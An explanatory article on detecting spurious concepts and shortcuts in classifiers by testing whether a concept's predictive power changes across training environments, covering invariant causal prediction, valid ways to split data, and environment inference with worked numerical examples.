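# Detecting spurious concepts by comparing their predictive power across training environments

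## Spurious concepts and training environments

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cow" and "camel" or chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Most classifiers learn from examples, and they can pick up properties that merely happen to accompany a category in those examples, such as the grass under a cow. To find such properties, an analyst can split the training data into environments according to how it was collected, for instance by hospital or country, and measure how well each property predicts the category in each environment. A property is suspect if its predictive power changes from one environment to another.

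### Learning from labelled examples

The usual way to build a classifier is supervised learning. The developer starts with a training set of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, such as a photograph, and each y is its label, the correct category. A loss function puts a number on how bad each prediction is. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Training then searches a family of possible functions f for the one with the lowest average loss over the training set:

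R(f) = (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This average is the empirical risk, and minimising it is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). With the 0-or-1 loss, ERM means making as few mistakes as possible across all the training examples combined.

A classifier's low error on old examples is useful only if it carries over to new ones. The standard argument that it will carry over assumes that every example, old or new, is drawn independently from the same distribution. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption. It acknowledges that real populations change over time and depend on geography and social context but, as is common in learning theory, says little more about this. The argument gives no guarantee for a classifier applied to data from a different distribution, called out-of-distribution data.

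The formula for R(f) does not specify which features the classifier should use. If the grass in a photograph helps to predict "cow", a function that uses the grass has lower empirical risk than one that ignores it, so ERM will select it over the other.

### Concepts and shortcuts

Here, a concept is a property a person can name, such as "grass" or "striped", that may be present in an input and represented inside a model. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use the word more broadly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and allows for concepts that no human language has a word for. Comparing concepts across environments requires the narrower sense because somebody has to list the candidates and interpret the result. "Feature" is a related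 but looser term. Barez and colleagues reserve it for the structure inside a network that corresponds to a concept, while much of the literature on spurious correlation uses it for any property of the input.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the researchers put the shapes in other positions, because it had learned position instead of shape. At least three rules, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), would have solved the original task, so no test on pictures of the original kind could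 show which one the network had learned.

Geirhos and colleagues call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it does well on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data of a different kind. Here the word also refers to the concept the rule relies on, so position is the shortcut in the star-and-moon network.

The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. *RoentMod*, a paper on chest X-ray models, adds the patient's age and sex and the presence of pacemakers and tubes to the known stand-ins for disease.

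More data does not by itself remove shortcuts, and some shortcuts are invisible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. They assigned each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, one of 22 compression settings, and varied how often images got their own category's setting rather than a random one. As the link grew stronger, the trained networks became worse at recognising ordinary photographs. But their accuracy rose on test photographs compressed by the same scheme as the training set, so that test alone would have made the networks seem to be improving. Larger and more general models have had similar trouble with visible cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 misleading patterns and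 found that even the best models of that time often relied on them.

### What shuffling throws away

When a test set from the same source cannot expose a shortcut, the training data often contain other evidence that could, but standard practice destroys it.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that has served as a benchmark since the 1990s, as an example of how mixing data from different sources can prevent comparisons between them. The digits come from a larger collection by NIST, the US standards institute. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) recounts that some 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the original training digits, while 500 high school students wrote the original test digits, which were much harder to read. The makers of MNIST wanted similar training and test sets, so they split the students between the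 two and filled the rest of each set with digits from the Census employees. This was sensible for a benchmark, but it meant that users could no longer check whether a property of a pen stroke indicated a "7" equally well in both groups. Yadav and Bottou had to reconstruct the lost processing steps, largely by matching images pixel by pixel, before they could trace each digit to its writer.

Arjovsky and colleagues remark that people, not nature, shuffle data, and they propose keeping it in separate environments instead. An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital, country, period, or group of writers. Each environment e has its own dataset and probability distribution P(Xᵉ, Yᵉ) over inputs and labels. The kinds of inputs and labels are the same in every environment, and only the distribution may differ.

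Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that it is generally impossible to learn which features are invariant without a division into environments, unless one has further assumptions or information. An algorithm therefore cannot be relied on to rediscover the environments from the pooled data alone, so the record of where each example came from is worth keeping, even where it looks like clerical detail.

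### Cows, camels and two countries

A thought experiment from Arjovsky and colleagues illustrates the problem with pooling. A classifier is trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels stand in the desert. The trained network then fails on clear pictures of cows on a beach.

Suppose there are two training environments, each a set of photographs from a different country, with 500 images of cows and 500 of camels. In the first country, 400 cows and 100 camels stand on grass, so the rule "grass means cow, no grass means camel" is right 80% of the time. In the second, 450 cows and 50 camels stand on grass, so the rule is right 90% of the time. The percentages for cows come from Arjovsky and colleagues, and those for camels are set to match so that the rule is equally accurate for both animals.

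A second concept is the shape of the animal's body. Some animals are half hidden or face the camera, and some images are mislabeled, so suppose that shape agrees with the label in 75% of images. The exact figure is illustrative, but it must be the same in both countries.

| Rule | First country | Second country | Both pooled | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass means cow | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
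| Cow-shaped body means cow | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

On the pooled data, the grass rule is more accurate than the shape rule, 85% to 75%. The last column describes a third environment, where only 10% of cows and 90% of camels stand on grass. The grass rule is only 10% accurate there, far worse than chance, while the shape rule is as accurate as before.

Letting the classifier use both concepts at once makes no difference here if grass and shape err independently among images with the same label. For an image with grass and a camel-shaped body, the grass multiplies the odds of "cow" in the pooled data by 85/15, about 5.7, and the camel shape divides them by 3. The resulting odds are about 1.9 to 1, or a 65% chance of a cow, so the best guess is still "cow". The classifier with the fewest errors on the pooled data therefore follows the grass whenever the two concepts disagree. Its answers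 are the same as the grass rule's, and it too scores 10% in the third place.

Arjovsky and colleagues ran an experiment with the same proportions. They split MNIST digits into two classes (0 to 4 and 5 to 9), flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit could predict the label at most 75% of the time, and coloured each image red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A network trained by ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. The same kind of network trained on grey images reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test. The colour was artificial, so the experiment does not show how often real data behave like this, but it confirms that ordinary training relies on a spurious feature when that feature is the better predictor in the training data.

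The pooled figure for grass, 85%, gives no hint of trouble. It would be the same if grass agreed with the label 85% of the time in both countries, or 70% in one and 100% in the other. A random sample held back from the pooled data for testing would give about 85% as well. Only the first two columns of the table, side by side, show that grass moves and shape does not. (Whether a movement of ten points is more than chance depends on the number of images, and is a matter for a statistical test.)

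### Three meanings of "spurious"

"Spurious" has at least three meanings in machine learning, and writers switch between them, so it is too early to conclude from the comparison that grass is spurious.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but arises by chance or because a third variable drives both of the others. Grass is spurious in this sense as a sign of a cow, because a cow standing on sand is still a cow. This is the textbook definition, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition.

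Far more often, "spurious" means unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Bell and Wang found that the most common objection to correlations, made in 126 papers (44% of their sample), was that they fail to generalise to other data.

Sometimes "spurious" expresses a judgement, based on the classifier's purpose, that the model should not use a correlation, regardless of its causes or stability. Bell and Wang found 104 papers that called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, 80 because it was harmful, and 53 because a human would not use it (a paper could count in more than one category).

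Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) give both the causal and the stability meaning of "spurious" in *Discover and Cure*, which turns the comparison of environments into a full procedure for images. In the causal sense, spurious attributes are not causally related to the true label but correlate with it in the training data because of biased or unbalanced sampling. For example, a bed does not make an animal a cat, though most photographs of cats may come from bedrooms. For their own work they adopt the stability meaning, under which an attribute is spurious if its presence correlates with the label "in some environments but not others". Taken literally, this is a little too strict, since grass correlates with "cow" in both countries and only the strength of the correlation differs. However, they compute a score based on variance across environments, which also picks up differences in strength.

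All three meanings apply to grass, so the example of cows and camels is good for teaching but slightly misleading. Bell and Wang describe a correlation that is steady but not causal: tidal range varies with the brightness of the night because the moon affects both. Moonlight would therefore be a reasonable predictor of tides. They also describe a steady correlation that many people would not want a model to use. Abusive comments online mention minority groups disproportionately often, but a toxicity filter that relies on this will penalize harmless comments in which people say that they are gay. A comparison across environments could fail to flag either correlation. It could also wrongly flag body shape, which is exactly what the classifier should use. If photographers in the second country worked from much further away, body shape would agree with the label less often there and would look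 unstable.

It is therefore safer to distinguish four terms. An *unstable* concept is one whose predictive relation to the label differs between environments, and an *invariant* concept is one whose relation is the same in every environment considered. A *spurious* concept correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of what makes the label correct. A *shortcut* is a spurious concept that a trained model actually relies on. Instability can be measured from data, but identifying a spurious concept also requires some knowledge of what the label means, and identifying a shortcut requires examining a model.

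*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between invariant and unstable features in terms of probability. The label is independent of the environment given an invariant feature, but not given a spurious one (the paper uses "spurious" in the stability sense). In the example, if we know only that a photograph contains grass, the chance that it shows a cow is 80% or 90%, depending on the country. If we know only that the body is cow-shaped, the chance is 75% whatever the country.

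The method thus measures instability. Given labelled data from two or more environments and a list of candidate concepts, it looks for concepts whose power to predict the label changes from one environment to another. It can succeed only if the environments differ in the right way. Wu and colleagues point out that if every cat in the training data came with a bed, the data could not show whether the label referred to the cat or the bed. Even when the method finds an unstable concept, analysts need an argument about causes to conclude that the concept is spurious, and they need to decide what the classifier is for before concluding that the model should not use it.

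## Why a changing correlation counts as evidence

The argument that links instability to causes comes from statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a target variable and its direct causes, the variables that affect it with no other measured variable in between. If someone interferes with everything in the system except the process that produces the target, the target still depends on its direct causes in the same way. Economists have discussed this property as "autonomy" since the 1940s. Peters and colleagues use it in reverse, to identify the direct causes.

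### Premises and conclusion

Applied to a label, the argument has four steps:

1. A single process produces the label from its direct causes and some random noise, and the noise is independent of the causes.
2. The environments may differ in any other way, but not in that process or in the distribution of the noise.
3. Therefore the distribution of the label, given all its direct causes, is the same in every environment.
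4. Therefore, if the distribution of the label given some set of concepts changes between environments, either that set is not the complete set of direct causes, or one of the first two statements is false.

We can show step 3 by writing the label as Y = f(C, U), where C is the direct causes and U is the noise. Among examples with C = c, the label is f(c, U). Since U is independent of C, U has the same distribution among these examples as it does overall. The label's distribution among them therefore depends only on f and the distribution of U, neither of which differs between environments. This holds even if c is common in one hospital and rare in another.

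Step 4 is the contrapositive of step 3, so anyone who doubts it must doubt a premise. Premise 2 allows hospitals to differ in their patients' ages, their scanners and their treatment habits, but it fails if one hospital diagnoses pneumonia by stricter criteria than another, because the process that produces the label is then different. Premise 1 fails if an unrecorded variable affects both the label and one of its causes, because the noise is then no longer independent of the causes. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) raises this objection to the whole approach, arguing that hidden variables break the invariance it relies on.

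It is not obvious that a concept in an image can cause the image's label. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss this in a dialogue between two imaginary students. If an annotator looks at a photograph and writes "cow", the picture causes the label. But if the label on an X-ray comes from a biopsy, the tumour causes both the label and the shadow on the X-ray, and the shadow does not cause the label.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) works out that in tasks of the biopsy type, which it calls anti-causal, the stable quantity is the probability of the image given the label. The probability of the label given the image also depends on how common the label is. Suppose that at two hospitals, a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with a tumour and 10% of patients without one. If half the patients at one hospital have tumours, a patient there with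 a shadow has an 89% chance of having one. If only a tenth of the patients at the other hospital have tumours, the chance is 47%. The shadow looks unstable even though tumours show up in the same way at both hospitals. In such tasks, the comparison is fair only if the labels are equally common in every environment or the analyst corrects for the difference.

### A cause, a symptom and two environments

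Arjovsky and colleagues give a small numerical example with three variables:

X₁ ← noise with variance σ²

Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y, like a symptom of a disease. In one environment σ² is 10, and in the other it is 20. The task is to predict Y by least squares, using the linear formula with the smallest mean squared error.

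With a single predictor X of mean zero, the least-squares coefficient is Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). For X₁, the covariance with Y and the variance are both σ², so the coefficient is 1 in both environments.

X₂ is Y plus unrelated noise, so its covariance with Y is the variance of Y, which is 2σ². The variance of X₂ is 2σ² + 1. The coefficient is therefore 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), which is 20/21 in one environment and 40/41 in the other.

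When the regression uses both predictors, let N be the noise in Y and M the noise in X₂. Then Y = X₁ + N and X₂ = Y + M, so X₂ − X₁ = N + M. The best linear estimate of N from this difference is c(X₂ − X₁), where c = Var(N)/Var(N + M) = σ²/(σ² + 1). The prediction of Y is therefore X₁ + c(X₂ − X₁), which gives X₁ the coefficient 1 − c and X₂ the coefficient c.

| Predictors used | Coefficient | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
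|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | on X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | on X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | on X₁ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| X₁ and X₂ | on X₂ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone is the same in both environments. But X₂ predicts far better in both, with a mean squared error just under 1, compared with 10 and 20 for X₁. ERM on an equal mixture of the two environments therefore gives X₂ a coefficient of about 0.94 and X₁ only 0.06. Suppose that in a third environment something fixes X₂ at one million, which Arjovsky and colleagues explicitly allow. The ERM predictor is then off by more than 900,000, while using X₁ as the prediction works as well as before.

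Premise 2 is false as stated in this example, because the noise in Y differs between the environments. Given X₁, the average of Y is the same in both environments, but its spread is not. Arjovsky and colleagues accept this because the best prediction is unaffected. They require only that the average of Y given its causes stays fixed and that its variance stays finite and bounded. Peters and colleagues require the whole distribution of Y given its causes to stay fixed, so their method would reject X₁ here. The two requirements are equivalent for a yes-or-no label coded as 0 or 1, because its average is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution.

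### Three origins of a shortcut

X₂ predicts Y because Y causes X₂. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish shortcuts that arise this way from those due to a common cause or data selection.

If a chest X-ray shows a tube because doctors have already found and treated the disease, the tube is a shortcut produced by the label. The tube then predicts the disease well, but how well depends on how readily each hospital uses tubes. The coloured digits described earlier have the same structure, since Arjovsky and colleagues chose each colour according to the label.

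A common cause can link a concept to the label even if neither influences the other. Age, for instance, makes many diseases more likely and also turns hair grey. Grey hair therefore predicts disease, but less well in a country where more people dye their hair. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that two other things can vary here. If age affects the disease more strongly in one environment than in another, premise 2 is false. If only the proportion of old people varies, the premises hold, but predictions that rely on stand-ins for age can still change. Suppose 30% of old people and 10% of young people have the disease, and 90% of the old and 10% of the young have grey hair. In a population that is half old, 28% of grey-haired people have the disease. If only a fifth of the population is old, 24% do. An analyst with no record of age cannot tell whether this difference comes from the proportion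 of old people or from a change in how the disease or grey hair arises.

Selecting data can create a correlation between things that are unrelated in the world. Suppose half of all animals photographed are cows and half are camels, and half of each stand on grass. One archive keeps every photograph that fits the stereotype (cows on grass, camels on sand) and one in four of the others. The rule "grass means cow" is right for 80% of the pictures in that archive. A second archive keeps one in nine of the others, and there the rule is right 90% of the time. These figures match those for the two countries in the earlier example, even though both archives draw on the same animals in the same places. Selection can also break premise 2. If an archive keeps a larger share of cow photographs than camel photographs, whatever the background, the chance of "cow" given a cow-shaped body also changes.

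In all three cases, the strength of the shortcut depends on something local, such as a treatment habit, a fashion or an editor's taste, so one can hope that it will vary between environments, but it may not. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) gives two more examples of the steady correlations described earlier, which a comparison of environments would miss: the traces left by cameras and the conventions of annotators.

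### The guarantee of invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turn the argument into a procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP). For each subset of the candidate variables, ICP tests the hypothesis that the target depends on that subset in the same way in all environments. For the empty set, the hypothesis is that the target has the same distribution in all environments. The tests have a significance level α, such as 5%, which is the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a true hypothesis. ICP then reports the variables that belong to every subset whose hypothesis was not rejected.

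Let S* be the set of direct causes and Ŝ the set that ICP reports. The guarantee is

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

With probability at least 1 − α, every variable in the answer is a true direct cause. The hypothesis is true for S* by step 3 of the argument, so the test rejects S* with probability at most α. The answer is the intersection of all accepted sets, so whenever the test accepts S*, the answer contains only members of S*.

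The proof uses only the result of the test on S*, so α doesn't need to be stricter even though ten candidates have 1,024 subsets. Wrongly accepting another set can only make the answer smaller.

The answer includes a variable only if every acceptable set contains it. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) describes the result as a lower bound on the set of causes, and notes that finding all of them generally requires further, potentially restrictive assumptions.

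Peters and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with data on yeast genes. One environment consists of ordinary measurements, and the other of measurements taken after researchers had knocked out various genes other than those in the example. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied clearly more in the knockout data, which rules out the empty set. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. The set containing only YPL273W is therefore acceptable, so ICP must return either that gene or, if the tests also accept some set without it, nothing.

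The guarantee depends on how reliable the test is. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, tried several tests on simulated data with strong differences between environments. At a nominal level of 5%, one plausible design rejected the true set of causes in about half of the trials, and another rejected it in every trial. Even with the best design, at one sample size, the reported sets contained an average of 0.38 variables that were not causes. Patel traces this to runs in which the test had rejected the true set, so the reported set was no longer constrained to be a subset of it.

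### What a rejection or an omission means

The guarantee covers only the variables that ICP reports, and the example with X₁ and X₂ shows where reading more into the result goes wrong. The noise in Y has variance 10 in every environment, which satisfies premise 2. In the first environment, X₁ has variance 10 and the noise in X₂ has variance 1. The table lists four possible second environments and the sets that pass with each, assuming enough data for the tests to make no mistakes.

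| Change in the second environment | Sets that pass | ICP's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | empty set, {X₁}, {X₂}, {X₁, X₂} | nothing |
| Variance of X₁ rises to 20 | {X₁}, {X₁, X₂} | X₁ |
| Variance of the noise in X₂ rises to 2 | empty set, {X₁} | nothing |
| Both changes | {X₁} | X₁ |

If nothing changes between two environments, every set of variables passes the invariance test, including the empty set, so ICP reports nothing. A single environment has the same problem, because relations that could vary look the same in it as relations that could not. Splitting one dataset in half at random does not help, because both halves follow the same distribution. Adding an environment with a different distribution can rule out more sets. With perfect tests, and provided that the premises still hold, this can add variables to ICP's answer but cannot remove any.

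If only the noise in X₂ changes, ICP leaves X₁ out of its answer even though X₁ is the cause of Y. The distribution of Y is the same in both environments, so the empty set passes. ICP reports only the variables that appear in every passing set, so it reports none. A variable's omission is therefore not evidence that it is spurious. The same thing would happen with the cows and camels. Each country has 500 of each, so the empty set passes, and ICP would report neither grass nor body shape. It would still reject the set containing only grass, and that rejection, rather than the final answer, is the reason to suspect that grass is spurious.

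If only X₁ changes, the set {X₁, X₂} passes the invariance test even though X₂ is an effect of Y. The coefficient on X₂ alongside X₁ is 10/11 in both environments, because the change does not affect anything between Y and X₂. Invariance alone therefore does not prove causation. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom shifts with skin tone, but another may not. If it does not, it is invariant and useful for prediction without being a cause.

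Patel proves that, if the environments vary enough in the right places, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all of the target's direct causes and none of its effects. Even then, an invariant set can contain variables that have no influence on the target. In simulations with eight variables, three of them causes, Patel's test accepted 92% to 100% of the sets made up of the three causes and one other variable that the target did not influence.

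Rejection is ambiguous too, because it counts against a set of variables without showing which one is responsible. When both changes occur, {X₁, X₂} fails and the coefficients on both variables move, even though X₁ is as good a cause as before. A set with one member can also fail for reasons outside the set. Suppose that stripes and a horse-like body together make an animal a zebra. In a safari park where zebras are the only striped animals, every striped animal is a zebra. In a zoo with as many tigers as zebras, and no other striped animals, only half are. The predictive power of stripes alone therefore changes between the two places, although stripes and body shape together identify zebras perfectly in both.

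Patel states that invariance is a property of a set of variables, and that the relation between the target and just one of its direct causes will usually vary as the other causes vary. ICP's guarantee therefore does not extend to a check that tests concepts one at a time, though such a check can still identify concepts that may be spurious.

### Is invariance what makes something worth learning?

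Arjovsky and colleagues call invariance the main feature of causation, rather than just a clue to causes. They mention the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It is hard to say which of these quantities causes which, but the relation is useful because it holds across experiments.

One of them, Lopez-Paz (2026), has since gone further in *Against All Likelihood*, arguing that the truth of a statement should depend on its invariance across relevant changes of circumstance, not on its probability under a single distribution. If someone filled a language model's training data with the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin", the model would assign it a high probability. A person would also want to hear it from newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias, and would dismiss it if all the other sources contradicted the largest one. Lopez-Paz takes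 this idea of objectivity from the philosopher Robert Nozick and sums it up for machine learning as "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations."

Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), takes a more modest position. Its goal is to predict well in new conditions, rather than to find causality or invariance for its own sake. Invariance is valuable because one can test for it statistically, even where nobody can draw a causal graph. This position is enough to justify the check on concepts.

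Lopez-Paz acknowledges a difficulty with the stronger view, which is that someone has to decide which changes of circumstance are relevant, and there is no recipe for doing so. A relation that is invariant across ten hospitals in one country may not hold in another country. He names the "scaling hypothesis" as the main counterargument. It holds that with enough data, a model would see every correlation in every environment and would need no separate principle of invariance. He replies that new environments keep appearing, so a model in use is always partly outside its training distribution. That is a good reason not to rely on scale alone, but it also applies to invariance, since a relation that has held in every environment so far may fail in the next.

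Kostin and colleagues raise a more practical objection. On realistic benchmarks, plain ERM often outperforms methods that look for invariant predictors. They give two reasons. The available environments often do not determine which features are invariant, and even when they do, a model restricted to those features may predict poorly where it is deployed. In the skin cancer example, a model that uses only the causes ignores the symptoms, including one that might have predicted well.

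Their own results, for linear regression with a few labelled examples from the new environment, are mixed. Knowing which sets of features might be invariant helps if the predictors based on those sets have different enough errors in the new environment, as they tend to when the environments differ greatly. If these differences in error are too small for the number of labelled examples, no algorithm can reliably benefit from that knowledge.

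## Obtaining environments

An analyst can get environments from records of how the data was collected, from deliberate interventions, from a split on some other recorded variable, or from an algorithm that infers a split from the examples. This list runs roughly from most to least trustworthy, because the later sources depend more on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

### Recorded conditions and interventions

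The usual candidates for environments are site, period and instrument. They are often recorded with the data, and they differ in habits, equipment and scenery, which are the kinds of things shortcuts depend on. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) note in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that medical images may come with many such records, such as the hospital, department and device, but that it may not be clear which to use. How the examples ended up in each environment also matters. If a hospital reserves its portable scanner for patients who are too ill to stand, the choice of scanner depends partly on the disease, so the X-rays should not be divided by scanner.

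In an experiment, researchers change something on purpose and treat the data with and without the change as different environments, as with the yeast knockouts described earlier. The method of Peters and colleagues allows random interventions on unknown variables, provided that they do not change the process that produces the target. A simple intervention on images is to paste the same animals onto new backgrounds.

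Interventions would be the best way to obtain environments if they weren't limited to what somebody thought to change. A researcher who swaps image backgrounds will learn about backgrounds, but not about traces of image compression. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, call this a paradox because one needs environments to find spurious correlations, but needs to know the spurious correlations to define good environments. Their method trains a classifier while learning which transformations of the data, such as rotations by various angles, to use as environments. The analyst doesn't have to pick the angles, but somebody still has to supply the kinds of transformation.

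### The rule for a valid split

Even if all the data come from one setting, Peters and colleagues allow an analyst to split them on a recorded variable U, provided that U is neither the label nor a direct or indirect effect of the label. The easiest way to be sure is to choose something that came before the label in time. Any function h of U will also do, such as "before or after June" instead of the exact date. The rule works because the label, given its direct causes C, is independent of everything except its own effects:

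P(Y | C, h(U) = z) = P(Y | C) for every value z

A valid split therefore cannot make the full set of direct causes look unstable, but a split on an effect of the label can. Take 2,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, in which body shape agrees with the label 75% of the time for both animals, and divide them in three ways:

- by the month in which the photographer took them;
- by album, where an editor has read the labels and filed 80% of the cows and 20% of the camels under "farm" and the rest under "travel";
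- by a reviewer's flag, where a second annotator looking for labelling mistakes has marked 60% of the photographs in which shape and label disagree and 10% of those in which they agree.

| Split | Part | Images | Cows among the cow-shaped bodies | Accuracy of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | January to June | 1,000 | 75% | 75% |
| Month | July to December | 1,000 | 75% | 75% |
| Album | Farm | 1,000 | 92% | 75% |
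| Album | Travel | 1,000 | 43% | 75% |
| Flag | Flagged | 450 | 33% | 33% |
| Flag | Not flagged | 1,550 | 87% | 87% |

The photographs are the same throughout. Splitting them by album distorts the comparison only by changing how common cows are, as with the two hospitals that had different numbers of tumours, and weighting both labels equally corrects this. Splitting by the flag is worse, because cows make up half of each part and there is no imbalance to correct. A sound concept's predictive power still seems to swing from 87% to 33%, because the flag depends jointly on shape and label.

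A random split obeys the rule, since a coin toss is not an effect of the label, but as we saw with ICP, it doesn't reveal which concepts are spurious. If we split the 2,000 photographs from the two countries this way, grass would predict the label correctly about 85% of the time in both halves. The halves might differ by a percentage point or two by chance, but more data would shrink that difference. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves the general point for a model in which environments differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features. If that shift is the same in every environment, nothing distinguishes the spurious features from the invariant ones.

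Merging environments can hide a difference between them. Suppose the grass rule is right 85% of the time in a third country. If an analyst merges the first two countries (80% and 90%) into one region, the rule is right 85% of the time there too, and grass looks stable. Peters and colleagues show that ICP's guarantee still holds after such merging, but ICP may identify fewer of the causes. Merging also gives each environment more examples, which makes the tests more sensitive. Peters and colleagues suggest choosing the grouping in advance, or trying several and using a stricter significance level to account for the extra tests.

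### Inferring environments with EIIL

Sometimes there is no usable record at all. For this case, Creager and colleagues designed Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), which looks for the split that makes an ordinary classifier look as unstable as possible. It has four steps:

1. Train a reference model Φ on the pooled data, usually by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each example i a probability qᵢ of belonging to environment 1, with 1 − qᵢ for environment 2. Start from random values.
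3. Adjust all the qᵢ to maximise the sum, over the two environments, of ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖ at w = 1, where Rᵉ is the model's loss with each example weighted by its probability of being in environment e.
4. Draw each example's environment according to qᵢ, and train a new model on the two environments with a method that penalises instability.

The gradient in step 3 measures how quickly the loss in one environment would change if we scaled the model's outputs up or down a little. If the gradient is large, the model is over- or underconfident in that environment, so its outputs do not mean the same thing there as elsewhere.

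On the coloured digits described earlier, an ERM model relies mostly on colour. For a model that uses only colour, the split that most violates invariance puts all images whose colour agrees with their label in one environment and the rest in the other. Creager and colleagues take images of the same colour and compare their average label between environments, with labels coded 0 or 1. The averages differ by 0.1 in the original environments, where colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time, and by 1, the maximum, in the ideal inferred environments. A model trained on environments from EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for one trained on the original environments and 13.8% for ERM.

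This success depends on the reference model making its mistakes on the examples where the shortcut misleads. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the share of randomly flipped labels. With more than 20% flipped, colour predicted the label better than shape did, so ERM learned colour, and EIIL did at least as well as training on the original environments. With less than 10% flipped, ERM learned shape and EIIL failed. A reference model can also fit the training data too well. On Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting land and water birds onto mostly matching backgrounds, ERM eventually classifies every training image correctly, so EIIL worked better with a reference model that had not finished training.

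A more basic problem is that a test on inferred environments marks as spurious whichever concept the reference model used. Colour and shape err independently in these data. If the reference model follows colour, the ideal inferred split gives colour an accuracy of 100% in one environment and 0% in the other, while shape stays at 75% in both. If the model follows shape, shape gets 100% and 0%, and colour stays at 85%. The result is useful for identifying the concept the model relied on, but it is not evidence that the concept's relation to the label varies in the world.

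### Two processes, one dataset

Could a cleverer algorithm avoid this? Lin and colleagues, whose impossibility result came up earlier, show with an example why it could not do so from the pooled data alone. Two different processes each produce two environments of equal size, with shape and colour erring independently:

| Agreement with the label | Process A, by environment | Process B, by environment | Pooled, A or B |
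|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75%, 75% | 80%, 70% | 75% |
| Colour | 80%, 90% | 85%, 85% | 85% |

Shape is invariant in process A, and colour in process B. But the pooled data from either process have the same distribution, in which both features agree with the label in 63.75% of examples, only shape does in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data therefore can't distinguish the two processes, and any conclusion it draws about which feature is invariant is wrong for one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that for any pooled distribution in which the spurious features are related to the label, one can construct a second process that produces the same distribution but has different invariant features.

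They also trained networks on digit images from both processes and tested them on images where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method that requires known environments, did well on both processes. EIIL and ERM each did well on only one.

| Method | Knows the environments | Test accuracy, process A | Test accuracy, process B |
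|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023), Chen, Bian and colleagues give an even simpler case. A stable feature disagrees with the label in 20% of examples in both environments. A spurious feature disagrees with it in 10% of examples in one environment and 30% in the other, which also averages to 20%. In the pooled data, the two features are statistically interchangeable.

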